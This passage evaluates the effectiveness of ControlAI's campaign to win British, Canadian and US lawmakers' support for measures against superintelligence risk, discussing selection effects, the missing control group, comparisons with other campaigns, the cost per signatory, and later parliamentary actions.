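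The share who signed also excludes lawmakers who declined a meeting. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza writes that the 48.5% figure covers only lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI. Lawmakers who agree to meet are presumably more open to the subject than the rest. The rise from a third to a half may partly reflect which lawmakers ControlAI met later, because García Martínez says that supporters began introducing colleagues once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters. She also credits emails from constituents, the spread of deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress.

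ControlAI had no control group, so nobody knows how many lawmakers would have signed after a letter alone. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatories and had held just over 160 meetings. If about half the meetings produced a signature, roughly 45 signatories must have come some other way, such as by email. ControlAI could have invited lawmakers in random order and compared those it had contacted with those still waiting. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because lawmakers talk to one another.

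lgonza instead compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited unusually fast for its size. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians. But the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in a year, while ControlAI had fewer than 50 after 16 months. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and much more public support to begin with. lgonza belongs to a group that ControlAI staff helped found, and declares this as a conflict of interest.

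About three ControlAI staff worked on the British campaign for those 16 months, or roughly eight working days per signatory. If we assume each cost $8,000 a month, a signature cost about $3,100. Including all of ControlAI's staff, around 12 people, would raise that to about $12,300. Staff time per supporter was similar in Canada. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, describes briefing over 135 lawmakers since July 2025 as ControlAI's only staff member there, and over 40 lawmakers now publicly support a statement. In the United States, ControlAI reports over 100 briefings and 195,000 messages from constituents, but these figures measure effort, not changes of view.

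It is also unclear whether the lawmakers' views last, although some have gone on to act. In March 2026, 11 members of the House of Commons, including some signatories, sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order AI systems to shut down in an emergency. In September, more than 70 members of the two Houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill banning superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.
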